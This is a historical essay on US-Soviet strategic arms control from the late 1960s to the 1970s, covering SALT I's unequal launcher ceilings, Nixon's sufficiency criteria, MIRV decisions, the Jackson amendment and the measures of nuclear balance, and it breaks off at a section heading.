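Soviet fear of American ABMs fits the dates fairly well. In early 1967, when the United States had not yet decided to deploy any, Moscow showed little interest in limiting them. That September, after China had tested a hydrogen bomb, McNamara announced a light ABM system to defend against a Chinese attack, and within a year Moscow had agreed to talk. Nazarkin instead credits the American arguments against ABMs, which he says gradually persuaded the Soviet leadership. The fear of ABMs is also hard to separate from parity, because the Soviet Union had just spent heavily on missiles that could survive a first strike, and a large American ABM system might have stopped them from reaching their targets.

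MIRVs were a more distant threat. The State Department study projected that, starting in 1970, they would raise the American total from about 4,000 warheads to 8,000 by 1976. According to the study, Moscow would almost certainly see this as a serious danger, but the danger would make agreement harder. Moscow did not mention MIRVs when it proposed additions to the American principles in late 1968, though it may have avoided the subject because it wanted to develop its own MIRVs.

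Cost surely made limits attractive, but it doesn't explain when Moscow changed its mind. In January 1964 the CIA expected Nikita Khrushchev to hold down military spending to invest in farming and the civilian economy, according to the Office of the Historian. A freeze would have helped him do that, but his government turned it down. His successors gave the armed forces more money and agreed to talk only after several years of expensive military buildup.

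The quarrel with China pushed Moscow both away from and towards an understanding with the United States. In 1965 American analysts thought that the new Soviet leaders were taking a harder line towards Washington because they were competing with Beijing for the loyalty of other communist parties. Later the quarrel may have made an understanding more appealing, as Adam Ulam believed. But the worst of the quarrel, the border fighting of March 1969, came eight months after Moscow had agreed to talks. The fighting can help explain why the Soviet Union remained interested in talks under Nixon, but not why it agreed to them under Johnson.

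China also mattered indirectly, through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Cameron argues in a separate essay that the superpowers had a common interest in preserving a world they dominated. The treaty served that interest, but many countries without nuclear weapons wanted the superpowers to restrain themselves in return. Nazarkin thinks it was no accident that Johnson announced the talks on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature. The treaty explains the date of the announcement better than it explains the decision to hold talks, since the superpowers could have promised further disarmament talks in much vaguer terms.

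The Vietnam War is probably the best explanation for the delay. Soviet officials repeatedly told the Americans that the war stood in the way of better relations, and at Glassboro Kosygin wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East before arms control. On 31 March 1968 Johnson announced that he would try to scale down the war, and Moscow agreed to talks three months later, although the war was still going on.

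In 1964 Soviet diplomats had objected most strongly to inspection, and satellites removed that objection. By 1967 American officials considered their intelligence on existing Soviet deployments highly reliable. They could count missile silos from space, and the arms control agency argued that this was enough to verify a limit. The Joint Chiefs and the CIA were less confident, but the offer of March 1967 relied on such methods anyway. That offer is the closest thing in the record to the freeze without inspectors that Washington drafted after Khrushchev's fall but never proposed. Moscow's silence suggests that inspection had not been the only obstacle in 1964. But the war in Vietnam might also explain the silence, so the episode cannot prove that Moscow was waiting to catch up.

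## Why did Washington accept the loss of nuclear superiority?

The Soviet build-up made parity possible, but an agreement also required an American president who would accept it. Richard Nixon did so reluctantly, because his advisers could find no workable way to regain superiority and Congress was unlikely to fund an attempt. He also kept the American lead in MIRVs and accuracy, so he gave up less than a count of launchers alone would indicate.

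### From superiority to sufficiency

Nixon promised nuclear superiority in the 1968 campaign. In a radio speech he warned of a "gravely serious security gap" and complained that the American lead in ICBMs had shrunk from 50 percent when President Eisenhower left office in 1961 to a marginal one. Time found the claim true but misleading, since the United States had only ten ICBMs in 1961.

On 27 January 1969, a week after Nixon took office, a reporter asked him what superiority meant when each side could already destroy the other, and how it differed from the "sufficiency" that Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, favored. Nixon (1969), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that parity did not guarantee peace, because wars usually occur when each side believes it can win, and that superiority might drive the inferior side to build faster. He preferred "sufficiency", meaning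 enough military power to defend American interests and keep the country's commitments.

Nixon had not yet renounced superiority. He added that sufficiency would meet his own guideline for superiority, and probably that of his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, so a listener could have taken it as a politer name for the same policy. One of his later annual foreign policy reports, which Time summarized in *Nixon's World*, described sufficiency as a condition in which either power could devastate the other and neither was clearly superior.

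### The review

On his first full day in office, Nixon had ordered a study of the military balance. The order, *National Security Study Memorandum 3* (1969), covered a wide range of budgets and strategies for nuclear and conventional forces. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, led the study.

According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, military planners told the National Security Council in an early briefing on 12 February that 58 to 87 percent of the Soviet population would survive a nuclear exchange, but only 31 to 64 percent of Americans. The difference arose because Soviet warheads could deliver more explosive power and Americans lived closer together. Nixon called this an "astounding change" since the Cuban missile crisis. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its documents on the period describes rough parity as "surprising news" to him, though he had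 warned during the campaign that it was coming.

A week later the council discussed five options, ranging from "dominance" to a minimal deterrent. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*, Packard described two ways to achieve dominance. The first was to destroy all Soviet weapons before launch, but the United States had no way to destroy the submarines, and its bombers were too slow. The second was to defend American cities so well that retaliation would fail, but the Soviet Union could overwhelm the defenses at low cost by adding missiles and MIRVs. He concluded that dominance was "damn near impossible".

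### The four criteria

On 24 June 1969 Nixon approved a definition of sufficiency. The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969), also known as National Security Decision Memorandum 16, contains four criteria for dealing with nuclear attacks on the United States:

1. Enough American weapons must be able to survive an all-out surprise attack, and retaliate, to deter the Soviet Union from trying one.
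2. The Soviet Union must have no incentive to strike first in a crisis.
3. The Soviet Union must not be able to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would suffer itself.
4. American defenses must keep the damage from a small attack or an accidental launch low.

The second criterion required more than the ability to retaliate, because a country that can retaliate may still tempt an attacker if a first strike could destroy a large part of its force. Nixon's advisers already feared that the SS-9, a very large Soviet ICBM, could destroy much of the Minuteman force in its silos once it carried MIRVs. The fourth criterion called for only a light defense, which might stop a few missiles but not a full Soviet attack.

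None of the criteria required the United States to have more weapons than the Soviet Union. The third came closest to requiring equality, but it compared damage rather than forces. According to the figures in the February briefing, the United States was probably not meeting it.

The Joint Chiefs wanted a fifth criterion, the ability to ensure "relatively favorable outcomes if deterrence fails", meaning that the United States should come out of a nuclear war better off than its enemy. Laird's office objected that nobody could say what forces would achieve this. Kissinger thought the American position in SALT had to be based on the criteria, and relative advantage was not a realistic goal there. The Chiefs kept pressing for this criterion or a similar one until 1972, without success.

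Nixon also had doubts about the four criteria. At a meeting on 18 June he remarked that they "add up to massive retaliation, don't they? This isn't adequate." Massive retaliation was Eisenhower's policy of threatening an all-out nuclear response to aggression, and Nixon did not want that to be his only choice. He adopted the criteria six days later anyway, but in July he ordered a further study, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 64* (1969), of how well American forces could deal with less than all-out attacks. In 1973 the criteria were still the only formal presidential guidance on nuclear policy apart from the instructions for SALT, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* from that year.

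### Why superiority was out of reach

The most important reason was that Moscow could offset whatever the United States built. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020) describes a May 1969 memorandum by Ivan Selin, a Pentagon analyst, on programs to limit damage to the United States in a nuclear war. In the models, more ICBMs and ABMs could greatly reduce American deaths, but only if the Soviet Union did not respond. Selin expected it to respond because Soviet leaders would see the program as a bid for a first-strike capability. Further improving the defenses to keep up would cost another $1 billion to $6 billion and bring annual budgets to around $20 billion. Total American military spending in fiscal 1969 was $78.6 billion.

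Nixon and his generals did not object to superiority in principle. At the February meeting General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he would favor an ABM system that gave the United States a first-strike capability, "destabilizing or not", if he thought it was feasible. Nixon replied that it wouldn't bother him either.

Money and Congress also limited what Nixon could do. According to the official history, the Chiefs' main problem in these years was budget cutting by a Congress tired of the Vietnam War. In June 1970, when the deficit threatened to reach $20 billion, Nixon asked for ways to cut as much as $6 billion from a future defense budget. But Packard told the council that strategic forces were a modest part of the budget and that 20 percent more "isn't that much"; conventional forces were the real problem. Political opposition was a larger obstacle than cost. *America's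 Cold Warrior* recounts that in August 1969 Safeguard, Nixon's ABM program, survived in the Senate by one vote. Nixon could barely get even a limited defense through Congress, so he had little hope of winning a race for dominance.

The third reason was that the Soviet Union was still adding launchers while the United States had stopped. The staff paper behind the four criteria concluded that Washington could not regain a position that looked "markedly superior", because Moscow was unlikely to give up its hard-won gains. A limit on launchers now required the United States to give up very little and could stop the Soviet Union from pulling further ahead. The United States had wanted a freeze in 1964 to protect its lead, but by 1969 it wanted one mainly to limit its losses.

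Some officials also thought Moscow would end its build-up on its own. Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at SALT, later recalled a 1969 intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would stop building once it reached parity. He said he telephoned the general responsible to ask for the evidence and learned there was none. Nitze is not a neutral witness, since he persistently criticized such optimism, but the Soviet Union did keep building.

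### What Nixon and Kissinger said in private

Nixon regretted losing what nuclear superiority had made possible. In February 1969 he said that it had given the United States "freedom to act", and in 1972 he remembered the Cuban missile crisis as "no contest" because of a ten-to-one advantage. He also told the council that NATO's nuclear umbrella was "a lot of crap". The American promise to use nuclear weapons to defend allies was less believable if the United States could no longer strike without being destroyed in return.

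A memoir extract in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* concludes that under parity the democracies had to build up their conventional forces or risk political blackmail. In October 1969 the administration instead cut its planning goal from fighting two and a half wars at once to one and a half. This made the budget easier to manage but didn't solve the problem that bothered Nixon.

Kissinger changed his public position on nuclear superiority. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) notes that in 1974, after negotiations with Moscow, he dismissed superiority as meaningless, but by 1979 he believed that American superiority had been valuable and that a coming Soviet superiority was cause for concern. By then he was out of office and no longer had an agreement to defend. The White House tapes suggest that he was worried much earlier. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*,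 he told Nixon in 1971 that Soviet deployments were "scary" and might lead to a first-strike capability, which would give Moscow great psychological leverage.

Neither Nixon nor Kissinger valued arms control for its own sake. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* for February 1971, Nixon speaks of the country's "pathetic idealism on arms control" and recommends mentioning the subject often because of it. Shortly before he signed the first SALT agreements, he told Kissinger that he couldn't care less about SALT. But he did care about its political value, and told an aide in 1971 that it was "enormously important".

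### The decision to keep MIRVs

The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968. The administration considered a ban on them, which could have preserved rough equality in warheads as well as launchers. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon asked at the meeting of 18 June 1969 who would gain from a pause in testing. Wheeler did not think the United States would. He wanted enough warheads to cover more targets, and he thought MIRVs would get through defenses better. He said that one American interceptor could destroy all three warheads in the cluster the Soviets were testing, but that the American warheads were not vulnerable to a single shot. Laird thought the effects of a ban might be about even.

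Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, argued for a ban. He warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels" (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). In March 1970 Raymond Garthoff, a State Department member of the delegation, expected the United States to have more than 7,000 warheads on its Minuteman and Poseidon missiles by 1976. But the Soviet SS-9 was also big enough to carry many warheads, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union could have 4,600, with 3,300 of them aimed at missile silos and other hardened targets. Both sides would then have spent a great deal and be less secure.

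Nitze answered that without multiple warheads on its missiles (MIRVs), the United States might face a three-to-one Soviet advantage in throw-weight, the useful load that missiles can carry. He also reminded Nixon that the Johnson administration had already planned to add MIRVs when it capped the number of American missiles.

Nixon and Kissinger sided with Laird and the Joint Chiefs, and the missiles entered service from 1970, giving the United States a real but brief advantage. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five years of the first offensive agreement, even if Moscow deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974 and, by Kieninger's account, added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force. Kissinger later said, "I wish I had thought through the implications of the MIRVed world". Kieninger calls the decision self-defeating.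 It was shortsighted, though Moscow might have refused a ban that left the United States with the only tested system.

### Did Washington really accept parity?

In the traditional account, which Cameron broadly shares, Washington accepted the loss of nuclear superiority. The Joint Chiefs' history likewise concludes that American planners concentrated on preserving equality after 1972.

Other scholars see arms control as a way of continuing the competition. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer distinguishes three aims of negotiations (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that governments usually pursue several at once. In his later book *Competitive Arms Control*, he argues that American leaders used the talks to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was stronger. Brendan Green similarly argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that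 Washington never settled for mutual vulnerability and kept seeking an edge through better technology. The historian Francis Gavin, whom Kieninger quotes, thinks that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to regain superiority but that domestic politics and international conditions ruled it out.

Kissinger's briefing to the senators supports Maurer, because he told them that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. But he was trying to win over skeptics, so he had reason to stress American strengths. The private record is more persuasive, especially Nixon's remark to the Chiefs in 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves".

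Still, Nixon inherited the MIRV program and most of his force plans from Johnson, so he did not design SALT to produce the American lead in warheads. He also gave up most of Safeguard, which on paper was much more capable than the Soviet ABM system, although Congress might have canceled it anyway. Maurer is probably right about MIRVs, but the traditional account is right that Nixon stopped planning for a lead in launchers or for a way to escape retaliation.

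The American example is a weak guide to how a leading country behaves while its lead is still useful. Nixon accepted parity in launchers after the lead had gone and his advisers had told him that he couldn't regain it. He refused to negotiate away the American advantage in MIRVs, which he thought he could keep. If Packard had reported in 1969 that missile defenses could protect American cities, Nixon might well have chosen dominance.

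## How did SALT I make unequal ceilings acceptable?

The SALT I interim agreement, signed in May 1972, let the Soviet Union keep about 650 more missile launchers than the United States had. Nixon could accept the gap because the agreement left out most of the weapons in which the United States led, stopped no American program and ran for only five years. Many senators still disliked the unequal numbers, and in 1974 the two countries switched to equal totals.

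SALT I produced two documents, the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, because the two sides disagreed about which weapons to limit. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, Moscow proposed to limit only ABM systems, while Washington insisted on at least beginning to limit offensive forces. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would do both.

### The ceilings

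In the Interim Agreement, the two countries promised not to start building fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those under construction (Federation of American Scientists, 1972). The agreement gives no total for ICBMs. The familiar totals of 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers come from an official American narrative, republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), in which the Soviet number is an estimate that includes launchers under construction. Each country would check the other's compliance using its own satellites and other "national technical means", and both promised not to interfere with these or hide their launchers from them.

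The agreement allowed the United States to go from 656 submarine missile launchers on 41 submarines to 710 on 44, and the Soviet Union to go from 740 launchers to 950 on no more than 62 modern submarines. To exceed 656 or 740, a country had to retire one old launcher for each new one, either an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. It had to begin dismantling the old launchers when the replacement submarine started its sea trials.

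The United States could retire 54 old ICBMs to raise its submarine launchers from 656 to 710. If both countries had made every permitted swap by retiring ICBMs, the United States would have had 1,000 ICBMs and 710 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union 1,408 and 950. Their totals would have stayed at 1,710 and 2,358. Washington had some reason to welcome the Soviet swaps. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the Moscow summit, describe the older Soviet ICBMs as large and poorly protected, and therefore most useful in a first strike.

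A separate rule, aimed mainly at the Soviet SS-9, barred both sides from converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones. The Americans calculated that this limited the Soviet Union to 313 heavy missiles. The United States was limited to none, because it had no modern heavy missiles and could not build new silos for them.

This rule was weak because the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the day of the signing, the American delegation declared that it would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest existing light one. The statement was unilateral, and Moscow had already refused to accept a common definition. The two sides did agree not to increase the dimensions of their silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, but making a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper would increase its volume by about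 half.

### What the agreement left out

The table compares the two forces in 1972. The bomber figures come from the briefing notes, and the allied submarines are those Moscow counted.

| Category | United States | Soviet Union | Limited? | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 | Yes | Soviet Union |
| Submarine launchers | 656, up to 710 | 740, up to 950 | Yes | Soviet Union |
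| Modern heavy ICBMs | None | 313 | Yes | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight | Smaller | Larger | Only indirectly | Soviet Union |
| Heavy bombers | About 450 | About 190 | No | United States |
| MIRVs | In service since 1970 | Not yet tested | No | United States |
| Missile accuracy | Better | Worse | No | United States |
| Forward-based systems | Aircraft and submarine bases abroad | None comparable | No | United States |
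| Allied missile submarines | Up to 9, with 144 launchers | None | No | United States |

Counting bombers as launchers brings the totals to 2,160 for the United States and 2,548 for the Soviet Union, which cuts the Soviet lead from 648 to 388. MIRVs more than made up for the remaining gap, at least in warheads. According to the briefing notes, they were expected to raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos. Each Poseidon submarine missile could carry ten warheads.

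Each side had proposed MIRV limits that suited itself. The United States, which had already tested them, wanted to restrict testing and deployment. The Soviet Union, which had not, wanted to restrict production and deployment, but refused the inspections that a production limit would have required.

Some omissions helped Moscow. The agreement did not cover the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, and it capped throw-weight only through the limit on heavy missiles. It also did not cover mobile ICBMs, which neither side had yet. The United States wanted to ban them because they are hard to count from space. It dropped this demand six days before the signing and put on record that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

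### Which weapons were "strategic"?

Forward-based systems, the American nuclear aircraft and missiles in or near Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory, were the hardest omission to negotiate. Soviet negotiators considered a weapon strategic if it could hit the other superpower's homeland from where it was based. By that test, an American fighter-bomber in West Germany counted but a Soviet missile aimed at West Germany did not. American negotiators wanted to count only weapons with intercontinental range, which excluded both, and argued that the aircraft were part of a commitment to allies.

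Each definition favored the side that proposed it, since only the United States had such bases close to its rival. The Soviet definition better reflects the danger to each homeland, because a bomb from West Germany does as much damage as one from Nebraska. But it ignores the danger to Western Europe, which the American aircraft were partly there to offset.

The United States largely got its way in 1972. The two sides defined an ICBM by a range greater than the shortest distance between the northeastern United States and the northwestern Soviet Union. The SALT II treaty of 1979 put that distance at 5,500 kilometers (American Presidency Project copy). The Soviets agreed to leave forward-based systems out of the Interim Agreement but expected to return to the issue.

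The Soviets also claimed to have received some compensation already. On 17 May their chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said Moscow would accept up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together, which left nine submarines with 144 launchers for the British and French after subtracting the American boats. If the allies built more than they already had or were building, the Soviet Union would claim the right to build more too. Semenov added that the submarine ceilings only partly made up for the strategic imbalance in submarine deployment, and he wanted the United States to close its submarine bases abroad.

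A base close to the patrol area saves travel time, so more of the fleet can be within range of its targets. Suppose American submarines could spend 60 percent of their time on station and Soviet ones 40 percent. A fleet of 41 American boats would then have about 25 on station, as would a fleet of 62 Soviet boats. The briefing notes list forward bases and better on-station time among the reasons a smaller American fleet was good enough.

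Gerard Smith nevertheless told Semenov that the United States did not accept the validity of his reasoning. Semenov repeated his statement on 26 May, Smith repeated his rejection, and their leaders signed the agreement the same day. This awkward arrangement worked because neither side had to accept the other's account of the trade. Moscow could treat 950 launchers as compensation for Western bases and allies, while Washington could treat the same number as a cap on a Soviet building program.

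### Freeze or trade?

American accounts also disagree about how deliberate the exchange was. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's history, the agreement gave Moscow more launchers and throw-weight to compensate for American leads in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy. Kissinger said instead, in the White House's *Press Conference of Henry A. Kissinger* (1974), that the agreement froze an inequality that already existed.

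Kissinger's version fits the ICBM numbers better, since they were what each side had built or begun. His briefing notes stress the same point. The United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, and even with maximum effort it could not have had its next missile submarine before 1978. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 modern submarine missiles within five years. The notes recommend comparing the agreement with what would happen without one, not with an ideal agreement. American leads elsewhere made the freeze safe to sign but did not determine the numbers.

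The agreement's short term made the unequal ceilings even safer, because Kissinger expected the American lead in warheads to last until the agreement expired. By then, the Trident submarine (then called ULMS) and the B-1 bomber would be nearly ready.

The United States, like the Soviet Union, could also withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Smith warned that if the two sides did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years, the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty as well.

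### Equal limits on missile defense

The ABM Treaty, by contrast, set equal limits. Each country could defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos, with 100 interceptors at each site. The centers of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart, which made it harder to join them into the beginnings of a national defense. In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site each.

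Equal limits were much easier to accept for ABMs because neither side had built much. The Soviet Union had a system around Moscow, and the United States had nearly finished one at Grand Forks, North Dakota. An equal limit on ICBMs at the American level would have required the Soviet Union to destroy more than 500 launchers. The ABM limit mostly required both governments to give up plans, and Nixon's officials doubted that Congress would have paid for the American ones.

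But the two permitted systems were not equally useful. Critics complained that the Moscow defense gave the Soviet Union some protection against Chinese, British and French missiles, while nobody wanted the one the treaty allowed around Washington. This complaint was anticipated in the briefing notes. Equal numbers were still easy to defend in public, and the treaty could run indefinitely without either side appearing to accept permanent inferiority.

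### Senator Jackson's amendment

The Interim Agreement was harder to defend. According to the briefing notes, critics were expected to argue that it ratified Soviet superiority, because Moscow could catch up in MIRVs but Washington could not catch up in launchers. One skeptical witness, in congressional testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), called the administration's case "promissory" because it rested on the claim that these agreements, whatever their defects, would lead to better ones.

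Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State who supported large defense budgets, led the criticism of the unequal ceilings. The administration argued that American technology, bombers and bases offset the Soviet lead in launchers. In a press article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), Jackson answered that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers", because nobody could freeze technology. This was a good argument, since the United States might lose its lead in MIRVs within a few years, but the Soviet Union would keep its extra launchers for as long as the ceilings lasted.

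Jackson proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement, asking the president to make sure that any future treaty set American limits on "intercontinental strategic forces" at least as high as the Soviet ones. The word "intercontinental" excluded forward-based systems, which was the American position in the dispute over which weapons counted as strategic. The amendment did not explain how to compare the remaining forces. In a Senate speech quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009), Jackson asked for the United States to have the same number of ICBMs and submarine missiles as the Soviet Union, which would also have ignored the American lead in bombers.

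The administration accepted the amendment after Jackson dropped a harsher proposal, under which the United States would have threatened to cancel the agreement if the Soviet Union carried out a huge buildup. The Senate adopted the amendment on 14 September 1972 by 56 votes to 35 (Voteview), and the resolution became Public Law 92-448 (1972) at the end of the month. The law that approved the unequal ceilings also endorsed a declaration by Nixon and Brezhnev that both countries' security interests rested on "the principle of equality".

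The amendment only "urges and requests", so it could not legally bind a president, but its political effect was strong. The Interim Agreement was not a treaty, and the State Department had recommended that both houses approve it by joint resolution, which needed only simple majorities. A treaty would need two thirds of the Senate. After 56 senators had voted for equality, no president could count on 67 votes for a treaty that again gave the Soviet Union a higher ceiling.

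Nixon also won support for the agreement by promising to modernize American strategic forces. In *The United States and SALT*, a 1979 film in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, the man who had chaired the Joint Chiefs in 1972 recalled being "deeply concerned" about the imbalance. He backed the agreement because of Nixon's firm promise. The unequal ceilings on launchers therefore helped to justify spending on weapons they did not stop.

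### Essential equivalence

The new American standard was essential equivalence, meaning that the two forces should be equal overall but not necessarily in every category. Nixon used the phrase in his instructions for SALT II on 18 November 1972, two months after the Senate vote. He asked for equal numbers of ICBMs and equal throw-weight, with some freedom for each side to choose its own mix of forces. James Schlesinger, whom people associate with the phrase, did not become defense secretary until July 1973.

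Schlesinger treated the phrase almost as a doctrine. "This is our theology," he told officials working on SALT. According to the OSD Historical Office, he later told Congress that it meant symmetry in whatever made strategic weapons effective and in how countries other than the superpowers perceived the balance. The standard therefore depended partly on appearances. If other governments thought the Soviet Union was ahead, the balance could fall short of the standard even if the United States could still retaliate.

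In October 1974 Schlesinger told the National Security Council that when Nixon signed the 1972 bargain, American technology had offset the larger Soviet numbers, and the United States also had its bombers. But he worried that by 1985 the Soviet Union might have combined its larger missiles with MIRVs and better guidance. His preferred remedy was a limit on throw-weight.

Critics thought the Pentagon applied the standard selectively. In April 1975 the F.A.S. Public Interest Report, the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, complained that "essential" equivalence had become strict equivalence in whatever the United States was behind in. The complaint has some force, since the Pentagon wanted Moscow to give up its lead in throw-weight but resisted limits on American MIRVs and bombers.

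### From trading to equal totals

Kissinger kept trying to trade one kind of advantage for another. In June 1974 Nixon offered to extend to 1979 the Interim Agreement, which let the Soviet Union have more launchers. In return, the United States could have had 1,100 missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union 700. The Soviets refused. In August, after Nixon had resigned and Gerald Ford had become president, Kissinger raised a similar exchange with Schlesinger at a Pentagon breakfast. Schlesinger told him that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" if the missiles carrying them lacked accuracy and throw-weight.

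In October, Brezhnev proposed 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, with bombers included. He described the difference as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger saw little military harm in the offer, because the United States planned to have only 1,976 launchers and he did not think 200 extra Soviet ones would give Moscow a meaningful advantage. But he advised Ford to insist on equality because of how Congress and voters were likely to react.

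Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974. They agreed that through 1985 each country could have up to 2,400 launchers, including heavy bombers, and that up to 1,320 of these could be missiles with MIRVs. Moscow dropped its demand for compensation for forward-based systems, but it remained the only side with heavy missiles because the 1972 restriction on new ones continued. The agreement put no general limit on throw-weight.

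Kissinger told reporters that trading warheads against launchers had become too complex. A short agreement made the problem worse, because each side would spend it preparing for the limits to expire. Even with an extension, the Interim Agreement would have ended just as each side was most worried about the other's new weapons. A longer agreement solved the problem of early expiry but made inequality harder to accept. Kissinger said Washington would not accept for fifteen years the unequal ceilings it had tolerated for five.

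He also told them that forward-based systems were unsuitable for a significant attack on the Soviet Union. A week later, at a National Security Council meeting, he said that these systems could do a lot of damage in a first strike, much as Moscow had been saying for years. Schlesinger interrupted, "I hope you will not use that argument publicly."

The equal ceiling was generous to both sides. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and would have had to give up roughly 100, while the United States could build over 400 more than it planned. In 1973 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had written that he preferred equal totals, even at 2,500, to an agreement that gave Moscow more launchers. Requiring equal totals can raise the ceiling to the size of the larger force, because the larger side resists deep cuts and the smaller side wants the right to match it.

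President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty took the totals of 2,400 and 1,320 as its starting point. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote, and the Senate never approved the treaty. Each country said it would observe the treaty as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan continued this policy in 1982, according to the Aerospace Corporation's account of SALT II, and the United States abandoned the limits in 1986.

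### How well the trade held up

The Interim Agreement probably kept the Soviet Union from building some launchers. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I years, growing by about 200 a year. Five more years at that rate would have added about 1,000. But nobody knows whether Moscow intended to continue, and according to the briefing notes, it might already have planned to stop.

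SALT I did much less to slow the growth of what those launchers could carry. The Soviet Union successfully tested MIRVs in August 1973. Its new SS-19 had about twice the throw-weight of the SS-11 and fitted into the same silos. Washington had tried to prevent such replacements through its definition of a heavy missile, which Moscow never accepted. In 1974 Schlesinger calculated that sufficiently accurate Soviet warheads could destroy 90 percent of the Minuteman force, leaving about 100 missiles. Kissinger and the CIA's director, William Colby, replied that American submarines and bombers would survive to retaliate. They were right that the United States could still deter an attack, but the balance that had justified the unequal ceilings was changing.

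SALT I guaranteed the Soviet lead in launchers but not the American lead in MIRVs and accuracy, which lasted only until the Soviets caught up. A more durable agreement would have limited both launchers and MIRVs, for example by allowing one side more launchers and the other more missiles with MIRVs. Nixon proposed this kind of trade in June 1974, but by then the Soviet Union had its own MIRVs to deploy and little reason to accept fewer than the Americans.

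The two sides kept looking for offsets even after they agreed on equal totals at Vladivostok. They quarreled over cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead, and over the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that the Americans thought could reach the United States. Moscow had no comparable cruise missile program, and in August 1975 Anatoly Dobrynin complained that the Americans might gain "11,000 free warheads" outside the ceiling. That autumn Kissinger was considering leaving 300 Backfires out of the total in exchange for American FB-111 bombers and 200 longer-range cruise missiles at sea.

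## By which measure were the two sides equal?

American and Soviet forces were never equal by every measure at once. Soviet ICBMs could carry a greater total load than American ones from 1967, but the Soviet Union didn't catch up in total number of launchers until around 1972, and it still had far fewer warheads at the end of the 1970s. People could therefore honestly disagree about who was ahead, or pick the measure that suited their argument.

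### What each measure counts

A count of launchers shows how many missiles and bombers a country can send, and how many an enemy would have to destroy first, but not what they carry. In Santa Fe Corporation's *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), a study for the Pentagon, a Minuteman III with three warheads, a Poseidon missile with ten and a B-52 bomber with 20 short-range missiles each count as one launcher.

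The number of warheads limits how many targets a force can attack. The count doesn't measure the warheads' size or accuracy, and it treats bombs and missile warheads alike. The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) considers bombers less effective than missiles against missile silos and other urgent targets. Shooting down one bomber also destroys all the weapons it carries.

Total megatonnage is the combined explosive power of all the warheads, measured in millions of tons of TNT. It exaggerates the value of very large weapons, because a blast spreads in three dimensions while a city lies flat. The distance at which a blast can flatten a given kind of building grows with the cube root of the yield. The destroyed area grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with the yield to the power two-thirds.

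Equivalent megatonnage corrects for this:

equivalent megatons = number of warheads × (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

By this formula, a 20-megaton weapon is worth a little more than seven 1-megaton weapons, not 20. The CIA discounted large weapons further, taking the square root of yields above one megaton, because cities have irregular shapes and a huge explosion wastes much of its force outside them. The CIA assumed an attack on American cities, and Soviet cities would have given a different result. According to the 1967 State Department study, 67 American cities covered more ground than Moscow, the largest Soviet city, so large warheads made more sense for the Soviet Union than for the United States.

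Throw-weight, a missile's useful load, includes the warheads, the device that releases them, and any decoys. It measures potential, since a country with spare throw-weight can add warheads later. But bombers have no throw-weight, so comparing throw-weight alone leaves out a large part of the American force.

The last measure is the ability to destroy a hardened silo, which depends mostly on accuracy. Analysts express accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should fall. The CIA's score for a warhead, which it called the K factor, is:

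K = (yield in megatons)^(2/3) ÷ (CEP in nautical miles)²

Halving the CEP quadruples the score. A designer would need eight times the explosive yield to get the same improvement.

### One large warhead against ten small ones

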